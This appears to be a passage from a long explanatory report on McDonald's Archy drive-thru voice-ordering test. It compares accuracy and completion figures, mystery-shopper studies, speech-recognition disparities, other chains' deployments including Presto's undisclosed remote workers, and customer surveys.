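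The type of model has probably changed more than anything else. Apprente called its method "sound-to-meaning" rather than "speech-to-text", and claimed that it worked better in noisy places and with loosely phrased requests, according to the radio station Big 102.1 (2019). The software was meant to turn sound into an order without transcribing the words first. It is unclear how much of this method remained after IBM combined it with its own Watson AI. Archy is probably built on a large language model, which should help with corrections like the one that gave Adams nine sweet teas, but would not by itself stop a microphone from picking up sound from the next lane.

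McDonald's now claims that Archy is more than 90% accurate, according to *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026). That would beat every figure from the IBM trial but may still fall short of the old 95% target.

The Google computers inside restaurants are also new. Slow replies and poor connections are not among the published reasons the IBM trial ended, so the computers may matter less than the model to Archy's chances of success.

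McDonald's has also started smaller this time, with five restaurants compared with about ten when Kempczinski first described the earlier test. A small test is cheaper to fix and attracts fewer videos, but it also covers fewer accents, menus and noisy roads, all of which worried Kempczinski in 2021. He predicted then that customers would hear an automated voice in the drive-thru within five years, and Restaurant Dive took him to mean across the whole chain. Almost five years later, McDonald's was using the technology at five restaurants, which it would not name.

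## How accurate and how fast is AI ordering?

Restaurants with AI ordering now seem to get about as many orders right as restaurants where people take the orders, and they are about as fast. The best recent evidence is the *2026 Drive-Thru Study* by Intouch Insight, which sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains. Its shoppers got the right food on 91% of visits to restaurants with AI voice ordering, compared with 89% in its main study of 13 chains. But the AI visits were to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, so they don't show how well Archy performs. The only public figures for Archy are the franchisee's and the company's own.

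### Completed orders and correct orders

The franchisee's 90% is the share of orders completed without escalation, while the company's is accuracy. Suppose a driver wants a McChicken without mayonnaise:

| What happens | Completed without escalation? | Right in the till? | Right in the bag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software enters the order correctly, and so does the kitchen's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
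| The software misses "without", and the driver doesn't check the screen | Yes | No | No |
| The software enters the order correctly, but the kitchen adds mayonnaise | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software fails twice, and a worker takes over and gets it right | No | Yes | Yes |
| A worker takes over but forgets the change | No | No | No |

If both figures were exactly 90% and covered the same orders, the software would have completed between 80% and 90% of orders correctly without help. The share would probably be close to 80%, because workers correctly complete most of the orders they take over.

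A chain can have a low escalation rate and still have poor accuracy. Intouch Insight ran an earlier set of tests at Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's, and employees intervened on 22% of the 120 visits, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*. At the chain with the fewest interventions, staff stepped in on only 3% of visits, yet accuracy was 11 percentage points below the benchmark. That chain's software may have been too slow to hand orders to staff.

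McDonald's also doesn't seem to have said whether its 90% refers to whole orders or single items. If the software gets each item right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 66% of four-item orders will be right (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). Getting 90% of four-item orders right would require about 97.4% accuracy on each item. The company probably means whole orders, since that is how the industry normally reports accuracy, but the difference is large enough that it should say which it means.

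### What does 10% mean at one restaurant?

Archy would need about six months to reach the franchisee's million transactions if it handled nearly every drive-thru order at the five restaurants. If it handled only half, perhaps because it covered one of two lanes, it would have needed a full year, so the test must have started by about June 2025.

At a 10% escalation rate, workers step in on 110 of the estimated 1,100 drive-thru orders a day. If 100 cars come through in the busiest hour, a worker has to step in every six minutes on average. The worker can do other jobs in between, but can't go far from a headset.

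At a 10% error rate, the same restaurant would get 110 of its 1,100 daily orders wrong. Across roughly 14,000 US restaurants, that would be about 1.5 million wrong orders a day. McDonald's restaurants also make many mistakes when people take the orders. At the 86% accuracy that Intouch measured for the chain in 2025, a restaurant with 1,100 orders a day would get about 154 wrong. If the company's 90% figure measures whether customers get the right food, each restaurant using Archy makes about 44 fewer mistakes a day.

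If the company's 90% accuracy figure refers to orders entered in the till, most of the AI's advantage disappears. If the kitchen correctly prepares 95% of the orders it receives, only 85.5% of customers get what they asked for (0.90 × 0.95), which is about the chain's 2025 result. Tech Times UK rightly warned that the company's figure and Intouch's are not directly comparable.

McDonald's could measure the accuracy of AI ordering cheaply by checking 1,000 randomly chosen bags against recordings of what the customers asked for. The result would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Five restaurants serve 1,000 drive-thru customers in a few hours.

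### What the 2026 mystery shoppers found

Intouch's shoppers made 165 visits to each of 13 US chains in June and July 2026, for a total of 2,145. They also made 40 visits to each of three chains with voice ordering. They went at different times of day and on different days of the week, and used the same questionnaire for both sets of visits.

In its report on the previous year's study, Intouch Insight (2025) defines accuracy as the shopper's yes-or-no answer to whether the restaurant filled the order "correctly and completely", including special requests. A single wrong drink therefore makes the whole order wrong. Kitchen mistakes count too, so the questionnaire measures how well a restaurant with AI ordering works, and only indirectly how well the AI understands people.

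Accuracy at the AI locations rose from 82.5% in 2025 to 90.8% in 2026, while the main study's average rose from 86.9% to 89.3%. But the AI sample is small. Its percentages are consistent with 99 and then 109 correct orders out of 120, a difference of ten orders. If nothing had really changed, a difference this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The software has probably improved, but these visits alone can't show by how much.

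The AI locations' accuracy lead over the main study is even weaker evidence. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) highlights that AI locations "led" on accuracy after trailing the year before, but their lead over the 13-chain average is only 1.5 percentage points, or about two orders in 120. The plausible range for the AI locations' accuracy is about 84% to 95%, so they could be slightly better than the average restaurant or somewhat worse.

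Another problem is that the 90.8% seems to include 28 orders that people took from start to finish. Intouch's summary describes all 120 orders as ones in which an AI assistant replaced the crew member, but its detailed results show that the software took some or all of the order on only 92 visits and finished 77.

This probably doesn't distort the result much. If staff got those 28 orders right at the usual rate of 89%, about 25 were correct, which leaves 84 correct orders out of the 92 that involved AI, or 91%. The software's accuracy when it worked alone is harder to determine. It could be anywhere from 86% to 100%, depending on how many of the restaurants' 11 mistakes were among the 77 orders the software finished.

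The software finished 84% of the orders it started (77 of 92), a little below the 90% the franchisee reported for Archy. However, PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that only 40% of AI orders at the same three chains were completed without employee intervention, twice the rate of the year before. It cites QSR Magazine's 2026 drive-thru report.

Intouch's counts don't obviously produce 40%. Even counting the 28 orders without AI as failures gives 64%. QSR may have used a stricter definition, such as counting any employee remark during the order as an intervention. Two published figures for the same chains in the same year therefore differ by a factor of two. A completion rate means little without a definition of intervention, and the franchisee's post didn't include one.

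### Why the 2025 results looked worse

Most news stories about Archy that cite independent data use Intouch's 2025 study, which is now out of date. Its design was similar. In June and July 2025, shoppers made 165 visits to each of 13 chains and another 40 to each of three chains that were introducing voice ordering. Accuracy was 83% at AI locations, compared with 87% in the main study.

Intouch attributed 62% of the wrong AI orders to customization, which would be 13 of 21. People also struggle with special requests. In the main study that year, 51% of inaccurate orders involved changes to the ice, such as no ice or extra ice. In the 2026 main study, 43% of inaccurate orders had a special request that the restaurant got wrong. A worker can mishear "no ice", but can also enter it correctly and then add ice out of habit, so replacing the order-taker would fix only some of these mistakes.

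Intouch also found that orders were more accurate when an employee finished them. The software took the whole order on 72% of the AI visits, and 81% of those orders were right. On another 21% of visits, it started the order and then transferred it to an employee, usually because it couldn't handle a change, answer a question or deal with a sold-out item. Of those orders, 95% were right. Intouch concluded that people remained essential for complicated orders.

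The 95% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only about 25 orders. It also leaves out the remaining 7% of visits, on which the software only greeted the customer and employees presumably took the order. The published percentages imply that the software finished about 86 orders and got 70 right, while employees finished about 34 and got 29 right, or about 85%, only a few points better than the software. But the orders the software transferred to employees were harder, so employees may still be much better on equally difficult ones.

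The results from Intouch Insight (2024) belong to an earlier stage. Only 58 of 1,424 orders that year, or 4%, involved voice ordering, and Intouch warned that they were not a definitive measure of performance. Here are the three years together:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the AI group | 58 | 120 | 120 |
| Accuracy, AI group | 95% | 83% | 91% |
| Accuracy, main study | 89% | 87% | 89% |
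| Time saved with AI | 29 seconds | 21 seconds | 1 second |
| AI customers who had to repeat themselves | not reported | 34% | nearly 30% |

Small samples and different restaurants probably explain much of the movement in the figures. The technology is unlikely to have become much worse in 2025 and then recovered. The time savings also have different comparison groups, which matters a great deal.

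### Is it any faster?

The claim that AI ordering saves 21 seconds comes from the 2025 study. From the start of the order to when the shopper left with the food, service took 3 minutes 53 seconds at the AI locations and averaged 4 minutes 15 seconds in the main study. But the AI group covered only three chains, while the main study's average covered all 13, including Chick-fil-A, where service took 5 minutes 27 seconds.

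A fairer comparison uses the same chains. If the 2025 AI visits went to the same three chains as in 2026, AI's speed advantage shrinks from 21 seconds to about four, because ordinary restaurants in those chains had an average service time of 3:57. The accuracy gap doesn't shrink in the same way, because those restaurants also averaged 87%.

In 2026, Intouch itself compared visits to AI locations with visits to the same chains in its main study. The whole visit, including the wait to order, averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds at the AI locations and 5 minutes 15 seconds in the main study. The one-second difference is negligible, because if one of the 120 AI shoppers had waited an extra ten minutes, the AI average would have risen by five seconds.

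Faster ordering might not shorten the visit, because a driver who finishes ordering ten seconds sooner still has to wait for the car in front and for the food. If the kitchen is the slowest step, the driver spends those ten seconds at the window instead. Voice ordering is more likely to help when cars are waiting for somebody to answer the speaker. The *Emerging Experiences Study* (Intouch Insight, 2025) found shorter waits and service times at AI drive-thrus, but the comparison was with the previous year's study of human order-taking, so other changes may have contributed.

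The software also loses time when it doesn't understand what shoppers say. In 2025, 34% of shoppers at AI locations had to repeat part of their order, compared with 22% in the main study. Shoppers could hear the software well, since speaker clarity was better at the AI locations (98% compared with 93%).

Across the 2025 study, visits were 1 minute 25 seconds shorter when customers didn't have to repeat anything. Some of that difference must come from larger orders and noisier restaurants. If all of it came from repetition, the 12-percentage-point higher repetition rate at AI locations would add about ten seconds to the average visit. By 2026, the share of customers who had to repeat themselves had fallen a little, to nearly three in ten. Of the shoppers who dealt with the AI, 63% called the interaction easy and 22% called it difficult.

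McDonald's does not seem to have published any times for Archy. The chain's average drive-thru visit fell from 6:03 in 2025 to 5:11 in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026). Some of that drop may be due to which restaurants the shoppers happened to visit, but Archy can't explain it with only five restaurants using the system. The 52-second drop is far larger than any saving Intouch has measured for voice ordering, so McDonald's may save more time by improving its kitchens and windows than by automating orders.

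### How often do people get orders wrong?

Human workers are the right comparison for Archy, and they regularly get orders wrong. In Intouch's main study, overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 89% every year from 2018 to 2025. The 2024 result of 89% is close to a human-only baseline because so few of that year's orders involved AI.

Quartz reported an order accuracy score of more than 90% for McDonald's in 2024, and the chain scored 86% a year later. Fortune (2025) gave a six-year average of 88%, also based on Intouch's data. With 165 visits a year, each annual score could easily be five points too high or too low, so the drop may not be real. The six-year average is the safest benchmark, and by comparison an Archy restaurant that put the right food in 90% of bags would be slightly better than a normal McDonald's.

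All of these scores include the kitchen's mistakes. Much less is known about how often human order-takers enter orders incorrectly. Beckett (2024), an Intouch executive, repeated an estimate that human order-takers are 80% to 85% accurate and compared it with a claim that AI completes 90% of orders. This comparison confuses completion with accuracy, as do claims about Archy.

The estimate also looks too low. If order-takers got only 80% to 85% of orders right and the kitchen added its own mistakes, fewer than 85% of customers would get the right food, unless they or the staff caught many errors before the car left. Intouch's shoppers got the right food 89% of the time in 2026. If kitchens prepare 95% of orders correctly, order-takers must be right about 94% of the time to reach that figure (0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893). The kitchen figure is a guess, but if it is close and Archy's 90% is the share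 of orders entered correctly, Archy may still be worse at taking orders than the people it would replace.

Restaurants could reduce mistakes by both human and AI order-takers if they confirmed more orders. Intouch's shoppers saw a confirmation screen on only 44% of visits in 2026, although 85% of visits included some form of confirmation, on a screen or aloud. Archy's restaurants show the order on a screen, so some of their accuracy may come from the screen, which would help a human order-taker just as much.

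### Does it work equally well for everyone?

McDonald's has said that Archy is 90% accurate in English and Spanish, but it is unclear whether this figure applies to each language or only to the two combined. A combined figure could hide a large difference between them. For example, if four in five customers order in English and the rest order in Spanish, the software could get 92% of English orders right but only 82% of Spanish orders, and still average 90%.

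The best-known evidence of unequal speech recognition is a 2020 paper by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the two groups said identical phrases, so the main cause was how the software handled pronunciation rather than the speakers' choice of words.

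Speech recognizers can also make errors with speakers who pause a lot. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and another team tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, on people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with people whose recordings had longer silences, which are common in aphasia. At a drive-thru, the software is also more likely to interrupt customers who take long pauses, which would include many people who stutter.

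Speech recognition has improved since both studies, so the gaps may be smaller now. A drive-thru is also an easier task in one respect, because the software only has to recognize a limited menu and can ask again. But engine noise makes it harder, and a customer whose speech the software often misrecognizes will need more attempts even if the final order is right, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

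Nobody seems to have published drive-thru accuracy by accent, dialect, age or disability. Intouch's 92 AI visits in 2026 would be too few to compare these groups. If one shopper in ten had a strong regional or foreign accent, the comparison would rest on about nine people. McDonald's, with a reported million transactions, could easily compare how often customers in each language have to repeat themselves or end up with a worker. To compare accents or disabilities, it would need volunteers willing to describe how they speak, and a test in more places than five restaurants that are probably all near Chicago.

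## What happened at other restaurant chains?

Several chains have expanded voice ordering much further than McDonald's has. Taco Bell uses it at nearly 900 restaurants, and Bojangles, a chicken chain, uses it at nearly 500. But the largest chains have moved slowly, and Chick-fil-A has ruled the technology out. US regulators found that one supplier, Presto, had misled investors about how much of the work people were doing.

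### Wendy's

Wendy's is the closest comparison because it also works with Google. Its drive-thru voice assistant, FreshAI, runs on a large language model from Google Cloud and started at one restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in June 2023. By October 2024 it was in 36 company-run restaurants in Ohio and Florida and could take orders in Spanish, according to Kell's *Inside Wendy’s drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster* (2024).

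Before the launch, Wendy's developers worked in a lab on matching customers' words to the menu, so that a request for a milkshake would produce a Frosty, the chain's frozen dessert. Matt Spessard, the chief information officer, told Kell that people then spent thousands of hours in the Columbus dining room, asking workers and customers about the system. Wendy's also made the voice sound friendlier. McDonald's can get a language model from Google, but it presumably has to do most of this other work itself because its menu and customers' habits are different.

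The best-known result from Columbus is that service was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. This is weak evidence because it compares one restaurant with many others, and Wendy's doesn't seem to have published how fast the Columbus restaurant was before FreshAI arrived. If it was already 15 seconds faster than the average, the software saved only seven. The staff also knew that head office was watching, which tends to make people work faster. Mystery shoppers who compared AI and ordinary restaurants at three chains in 2026, including Wendy's, found a difference of one second.

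In early 2025, Wendy's had FreshAI in more than 100 restaurants and planned to reach at least 500 by the end of the year. Executives said early results showed gains in sales and labor efficiency, according to Restaurant Business' *Wendy's is expanding its drive-thru AI test*.

Wendy's does not seem to have said whether FreshAI reached 500 restaurants, or to have published a count for 2026. *Chick-fil-A Says AI Won't Be Taking Your Drive-Thru Order* (Giacomazzo, 2026) still described the rollout as under way in October. *Wendy's closes hundreds of restaurants after plunge in same-store sales* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Wendy's had 5,969 US restaurants at the end of 2025, so even 500 would be only about 8% of them, too few for FreshAI to explain much of the sales decline. The decline may help explain why Wendy's has been silent about FreshAI, though, because a chain that is closing restaurants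 has less money for new equipment.

Some customers have had trouble reaching a person. RetailWire's *Wendy's FreshAI* quotes a Reddit user who shouted "agent" to reach one, gave up and tried to order a quad Baconator. The system added a medium Sprite. The customer went back to shouting and was already angry when "Jessica" took over and asked them to calm down. One anonymous complaint can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a system needs to respond quickly when a customer asks for a person.

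Wendy's has shown that FreshAI, its Google-based voice system, can take real orders at more than 100 restaurants. There is much less evidence that the system pays for itself. If it clearly did, Wendy's would have had good reason to publish the figures and install it faster.

### Taco Bell

Taco Bell started working with the voice AI company Omilia in 2023. By mid-2024 it had voice ordering at about 100 restaurants in 13 states, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell to expand AI tech at drive-thrus*. Its parent company, Yum Brands, was also testing the technology at five KFC restaurants in Australia. Taco Bell planned to add hundreds more US restaurants that year. Restaurant Business reported that this would take it further with the technology than any of the ten largest US chains. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's technology chief, was still cautious and called voice AI "a tough piece of technology".

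In March 2025, Yum announced a second partner, the chipmaker Nvidia, and said it would install AI at about 500 restaurants across its four brands, according to Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025). The AI would take drive-thru orders, answer phone orders at Pizza Hut, and count the cars in drive-thru lanes.

That summer, videos of failed orders spread widely. Besides the prank order for 18,000 waters, a popular clip showed a man asking for a large Mountain Dew while the voice kept asking what he wanted to drink with it. The Mountain Dew failure is more worrying than the prank because the software could not complete a simple order. It may not have registered his drink as the answer to its question about drinks.

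By August 2025, Yum had slowed the rollout to reconsider it, Restaurant Dive reported. Mathews told The Wall Street Journal that people might do a better job than the software at very busy restaurants with long lines. Taco Bell would advise its restaurants on when to use the software and when a worker should monitor it and step in.

This advice weakens the financial case for voice ordering. Restaurants most need an extra worker at lunch and dinner. If a worker has to take orders during those rushes, the restaurant still has to schedule that worker, and the software saves time mainly in the quieter hours. It can still be useful then, since a worker on a quiet shift often has to cook, pack and take orders alone.

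Taco Bell pulled back only briefly. In July 2026 it extended its partnership with Omilia, whose system was by then at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. That is at most about one in eight of Taco Bell's more than 7,000 US restaurants. The company's own data showed that orders took about as long as with a human order-taker and were sometimes faster, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. Taco Bell also reported that workers stayed in their jobs longer at restaurants with the system.

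The count was still "more than 890" in October, when PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reported Omilia's claim that sales at these restaurants were on par or better. If the software's suggestions of extra items raised bills by much, Omilia would probably have made a stronger claim.

It is unclear which supplier's software failed at Taco Bell in 2025. Restaurant Dive says the Nvidia system reached about 500 restaurants before the rethink, but Omilia had also been supplying the chain since 2023. Taco Bell says it still works with several providers, including Nvidia. The growth since 2025 could therefore mean that the technology improved, that Taco Bell came to rely more on the better of two systems, or both.

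### White Castle and SoundHound

White Castle, a burger chain with about 350 restaurants, first tested drive-thru AI in a 2020 trial with Mastercard. SoundHound, a voice AI company, supplied the speech recognition, and another company's cameras recognized customers' vehicles. White Castle later worked with SoundHound directly, and in August 2023 the two companies announced that the system would be in 100 drive-thrus by the end of 2024.

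That would be nearly 30% of the chain. Restaurant Business' *White Castle is expanding its use of drive-thru AI* pointed out that the technology could be especially useful to White Castle because its restaurants are open 24 hours a day and night shifts are hard to staff. Using it at night also avoids the problem Mathews described at Taco Bell, because few cars come through then and a slow reply from the software is less likely to hold up a long line.

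SoundHound reports that Julia, its voice assistant at White Castle, takes each order in under 60 seconds and completes more than 90% of orders with no manual input. Both figures come from SoundHound's marketing, and like the franchisee's 90% figure for Archy, the completion rate is weak evidence of accuracy. White Castle doesn't seem to have published a restaurant count for 2026, so it is unclear whether the chain reached its target.

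SoundHound also stressed that its software worked without human help. QSR Web's *SoundHound, White Castle expands drive-thru AI partnership* (2023) contrasted this with a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which people outside the restaurant check or enter the orders. A few months later, one of SoundHound's competitors turned out to depend heavily on such workers.

### Presto's remote workers

Presto Automation began by making tablets that let diners pay at the table. It moved into drive-thru AI in about 2021, as it prepared to go public. From September 2022 it installed its own version of a product called Presto Voice, and it told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking.

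A person entered every order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, described the process in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker outside the restaurant, often in the Philippines or India. The worker read the text and entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer, who would have heard only an automated voice.

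In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone. Remote workers still had to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto reported that more than 95% of orders were completed without intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order could count as automated even if a remote worker entered all of it. Several senior people at Presto saw the problem. In January 2023, one executive objected that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

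Even the narrower claim was too high for many restaurants. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that where its own technology was in use, restaurant staff did not have to step in on an average of 85% of orders. They still had to help with about 15%, even though remote workers were entering nearly all orders. One likely reason is that the remote workers saw a transcript, so they might not have been able to fix an order if the speech recognition had dropped the word "without". Some customers may also have asked questions that only the restaurant could answer.

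The SEC also found that Presto had presented another company's technology as its own. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on software from Hi Auto, an Israeli voice AI company. Presto had mentioned Hi Auto as a development partner but had not made clear that Hi Auto owned and operated the technology.

On 14 January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, saying it had considered the company's finances and cooperation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The main provision involved covers negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone. By then Presto had lost its Nasdaq listing. A group led by Remus Capital had bought its assets and invested $18 million in the business, according to Fantozzi's *Presto Automation sold to group of venture capital investors* (2025).

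The SEC objected to what Presto told investors about its remote workers, not to its use of them. A restaurant could reasonably decide that a remote order-taker is cheaper or more accurate than software alone. But the savings would come partly from lower wages abroad, and improvements in the software would not increase them in the same way.

There is no public evidence that Archy uses remote workers, but McDonald's does not seem to have ruled it out. The franchisee's claim that 90% of orders needed no escalation does not rule it out either. If escalation means a handover to restaurant staff, 85% of orders on Presto's system would have needed none, even though people entered nearly every order.

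### Checkers, Bojangles and Hi Auto

Checkers and Rally's, the burger chain most closely associated with Presto, kept using voice ordering despite Presto's troubles. The two brands, which share an owner, began using it in mid-2021. Digital Transactions' *Restaurant Chain Checkers Rolls Out an AI-based Voice Ordering System* described the system as the joint work of Presto and Hi Auto. Checkers is therefore probably the company that the SEC's order calls "Customer A", which was Presto's largest voice customer and used Hi Auto's software in its restaurants. If so, the remote workers who entered every order for Presto's own system did not handle Checkers orders, although Hi Auto's system also had some human support at the time.

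By February 2024 the system was in more than 350 of the chain's nearly 800 restaurants, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2026, PYMNTS reported that it was taking 1.1 million orders a month and that the number needing help from the crew had fallen by half since January. Without the starting rate, that could mean a drop from 40% of orders to 20%, or from 10% to 5%. Customers can switch between English and Spanish mid-order.

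The same article says Checkers plans to expand voice ordering to more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027, only about ten more than it reported three years earlier. Some restaurants must have closed or stopped using the system in between, unless the two counts cover different things.

Bojangles has expanded more steadily with Hi Auto. Its drive-thru voice assistant, Bo-Linda, takes more than a million orders a week, and the chain plans to add another 100 restaurants by mid-2027, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). The companies claim a "98% success rate". This probably refers to completed orders, because ten months earlier Hi Auto (2025) reported 96% accuracy across all its customers, with a completion rate above 93%.

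A million orders a week at 500 restaurants is about 290 per restaurant per day. A McDonald's drive-thru takes roughly 1,100 by the earlier estimate, nearly four times as many. If the software hands one order in ten to a worker, that happens about 29 times a day at a Bojangles and 110 times at a McDonald's. McDonald's would also save more labor on the orders that go smoothly. But a system that works well at Bojangles could cause delays at a busy McDonald's, where the next car is usually waiting.

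### Why Chick-fil-A said no

Chick-fil-A chief executive Andrew Cathy told CNBC in October 2026 that the chain would keep people taking drive-thru orders. "We're not going to substitute that interaction with technology," he said, because hospitality was too important. The company calls its approach "human plus" and is looking at ways to use AI behind the scenes, Sataua reported.

Cathy presented this as a matter of hospitality, and it is good publicity at a time when many customers dislike AI ordering. It also suits the way Chick-fil-A's drive-thrus work. Employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets and take orders well before drivers reach the building. Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, told Sataua that these conversations make the wait more tolerable.

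The outdoor staff also let a restaurant take more orders at once. A speaker can serve only one car at a time. If each order takes a minute, two speakers can handle 120 cars an hour. Five employees with tablets can handle 300 at the same speed, and a manager can send out more people when the line grows. To match this with AI, Chick-fil-A would need more speakers or more drivers ordering on their phones.

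The chain has automated other parts of the process at its restaurant in McDonough, Georgia. The kitchen sits above four drive-thru lanes, and a conveyor can deliver a finished order to an employee every six seconds, or ten a minute. The restaurant can handle two to three times as many vehicles as an ordinary one, according to Giacomazzo. Customers either order digitally or give their order to a person. A single speaker taking one order a minute would leave most of the kitchen's capacity unused.

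This approach needs a lot of staff and enough customers to pay for them. A White Castle with three cars an hour at 4 a.m. could not afford five people in the parking lot. Chick-fil-A's refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the software is good enough. The company does not seem to have published a test of voice ordering, and its busiest restaurants mostly wouldn't need even perfect software.

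### What separates the expansions from the retreats?

Smaller chains have generally put voice ordering in a larger share of their restaurants:

| Chain | Largest published figure for voice ordering | US restaurants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers and Rally's | more than 350 (2024) | nearly 800 | about 44% |
| White Castle | 100 (planned for end of 2024) | about 350 | about 29% |
| Taco Bell | more than 890 (2026) | more than 7,000 | at most 13% |
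| Wendy's | 500 (planned for end of 2025) | about 6,000 | about 8% |
| McDonald's, with IBM | more than 100 (2024) | about 14,000 | under 1% |
| McDonald's, with Google | 5 (2026) | about 14,000 | 0.04% |

Restaurant Business attributed the big chains' caution to the range of dialects and ordering habits across the US. That is probably part of the explanation, but Taco Bell already operates the system in 38 states. The pace of installation may matter just as much. No chain in the table, whatever its size, has gone beyond 900 restaurants, and each new restaurant needs equipment, a correct local menu and trained staff. At Taco Bell's pace of roughly 400 new restaurants a year since mid-2024, McDonald's would need 35 years to cover the US. It could go much faster, since it is already installing the Google computers, but no other chain has done so.

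The chains also differ in how good they expect the software to be. Taco Bell was content to expand with order times and sales about the same as before, and it valued the relief for its workers. McDonald's wanted IBM's system to be at least 95% accurate, but its accuracy stayed in the 80s. Both chains were embarrassed by videos, so bad publicity alone doesn't explain why Taco Bell continued and McDonald's stopped. Taco Bell also had the option of letting workers take over when a restaurant was busy, rather than removing the system entirely.

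McDonald's may now be closer to Taco Bell's position. It has already told investors how much labor Archy could save, even though it reports accuracy of only about 90%. Either it expects the software to improve quickly or it no longer requires 95%.

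## What did customers object to, and how widely is the objection shared?

Most Americans would rather give a drive-thru order to a person than to AI, and the replies to the first video of Archy were mostly hostile. It is less clear how many people dislike AI voice ordering enough to eat elsewhere, and no public sales figures show customers leaving because of it. The best-supported complaint is that customers get stuck with software that has misunderstood them and have no quick way to reach a person.

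### What the replies on X can show

ABC News reported that by 8 June, reactions to @McFranchisee's post were largely negative, and many people wrote that they preferred dealing with human workers. A few liked the idea of a more streamlined way to order. The order in the video went smoothly, so the critics were mostly objecting to the idea rather than to a mistake in the video. Hardly any of them can have used Archy, which was in only five restaurants.

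Replies on X are a poor guide to how many customers agree, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write. Suppose 10,000 viewers of the video dislike the idea and 10,000 like it. If 3% of the critics and 0.5% of the supporters reply, the post gets 300 hostile replies and 50 friendly ones. About 86% of the replies are then hostile, even though the audience is evenly split. The audience probably wasn't typical of customers either, since an anonymous account about running a McDonald's is likely to attract restaurant workers and owners.

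The replies do show what bothers people. To find out how many others feel the same way, it is better to look at surveys.

### How many people agree?

In a July 2026 Fortune article, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, Hong (2026) argued that restaurant executives were misjudging their customers. The main evidence came from Metrigy, an advisory firm, which found that about 80% of consumers preferred human order-takers to AI agents. Only about 22% preferred AI, while businesses believed the share was roughly 40%. Hong gives no sample size. The 80% and 22% figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so they may come from different questions or different quarters.

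Metrigy may not have asked about drive-thrus. The Miami Herald's *Wendy's has a customer-service problem* reports that the firm found 84.9% of consumers preferred a human agent, and 80.1% still did if they were sure that either a human or an AI would resolve their issue. Hong's 80% could well be the second figure. People with an "issue" are usually trying to fix something like a wrong bill, which is harder than ordering a burger, so they have more reason to want a person.

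The polling company YouGov asked specifically about drive-thrus in a survey of 1,203 US adults around New Year 2025, weighted to match the population. A human order-taker was the first choice of 55%, while 20% preferred to order online and collect the food at the drive-thru, 21% had no preference, and only 4% chose an AI chatbot. This is the best survey for judging the backlash, although it is almost two years old and predates the Archy test. The majority for human workers is much smaller than in Metrigy's survey, and the people who prefer to order online are also choosing not to talk to a worker.

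Other surveys asked how people felt about AI without making them choose between it and a person. In one by the mystery-shopping company Intouch Insight, 45% "didn't like the idea" of AI taking fast-food orders, according to The Food Institute's *The Uncanny Valley of Voice AI at the Drive-Thru*. But in a survey by the market research company MX8 Labs, 61% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable ordering from an AI voice assistant, according to Modern Restaurant Management's *Reshaping the Guest Experience*.

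The most recent results come from Toast's *AI in Restaurants* (2026), which surveyed 850 US adults on 29 July. Half said they would not eat at a restaurant where AI took all the orders and there was no human option. Toast sells software to restaurants, so it has an interest in the answers, but it did not tell respondents who was running the survey, and some of the results, including this one, are awkward for a company in that business.

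| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How they would prefer to order at a drive-thru | 55% human, 4% AI |
| Intouch Insight | Whether they like the idea of AI taking fast-food orders | 45% don't |
| MX8 Labs | Whether they would be comfortable ordering from an AI voice | 61% would |
| Toast | Whether they are comfortable with AI they can see in restaurants | 49% comfortable, 23% uncomfortable |
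| Toast | Whether AI-only ordering with no human option would keep them away | 50% yes |
| Metrigy | Whether they prefer a human or an AI agent | 85% human |
| Metrigy | The same, if either would resolve the issue | 80% human |

These results are compatible because a customer can prefer a worker and still be comfortable with software. It can therefore be true both that most people prefer humans and that most people are fine with AI, and a chain or a critic can easily quote whichever finding it likes.

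In Metrigy's study, promising a good result reduced the share of respondents who wanted a human by only about five percentage points. Respondents may not have believed the promise, or they may have wanted a person for other reasons. They mentioned empathy, but also a human's ability to understand the issue and resolve it properly.

Speed and a human fallback seem to matter more. Faster order-taking was the AI feature Toast's respondents valued most, at 39%. When Toast asked what would make them comfortable with AI, the most common answer was always having a human option, at 61%. The 50% who would refuse AI-only ordering are more than twice the 23% who were uncomfortable with AI in general. But that question covered restaurants of every kind, and people may expect less personal attention at a drive-thru than at a table. Nobody seems to have asked the same drive-thru question with and without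 a promise of speed, accuracy or human help, which would be the best way to measure how much each matters.
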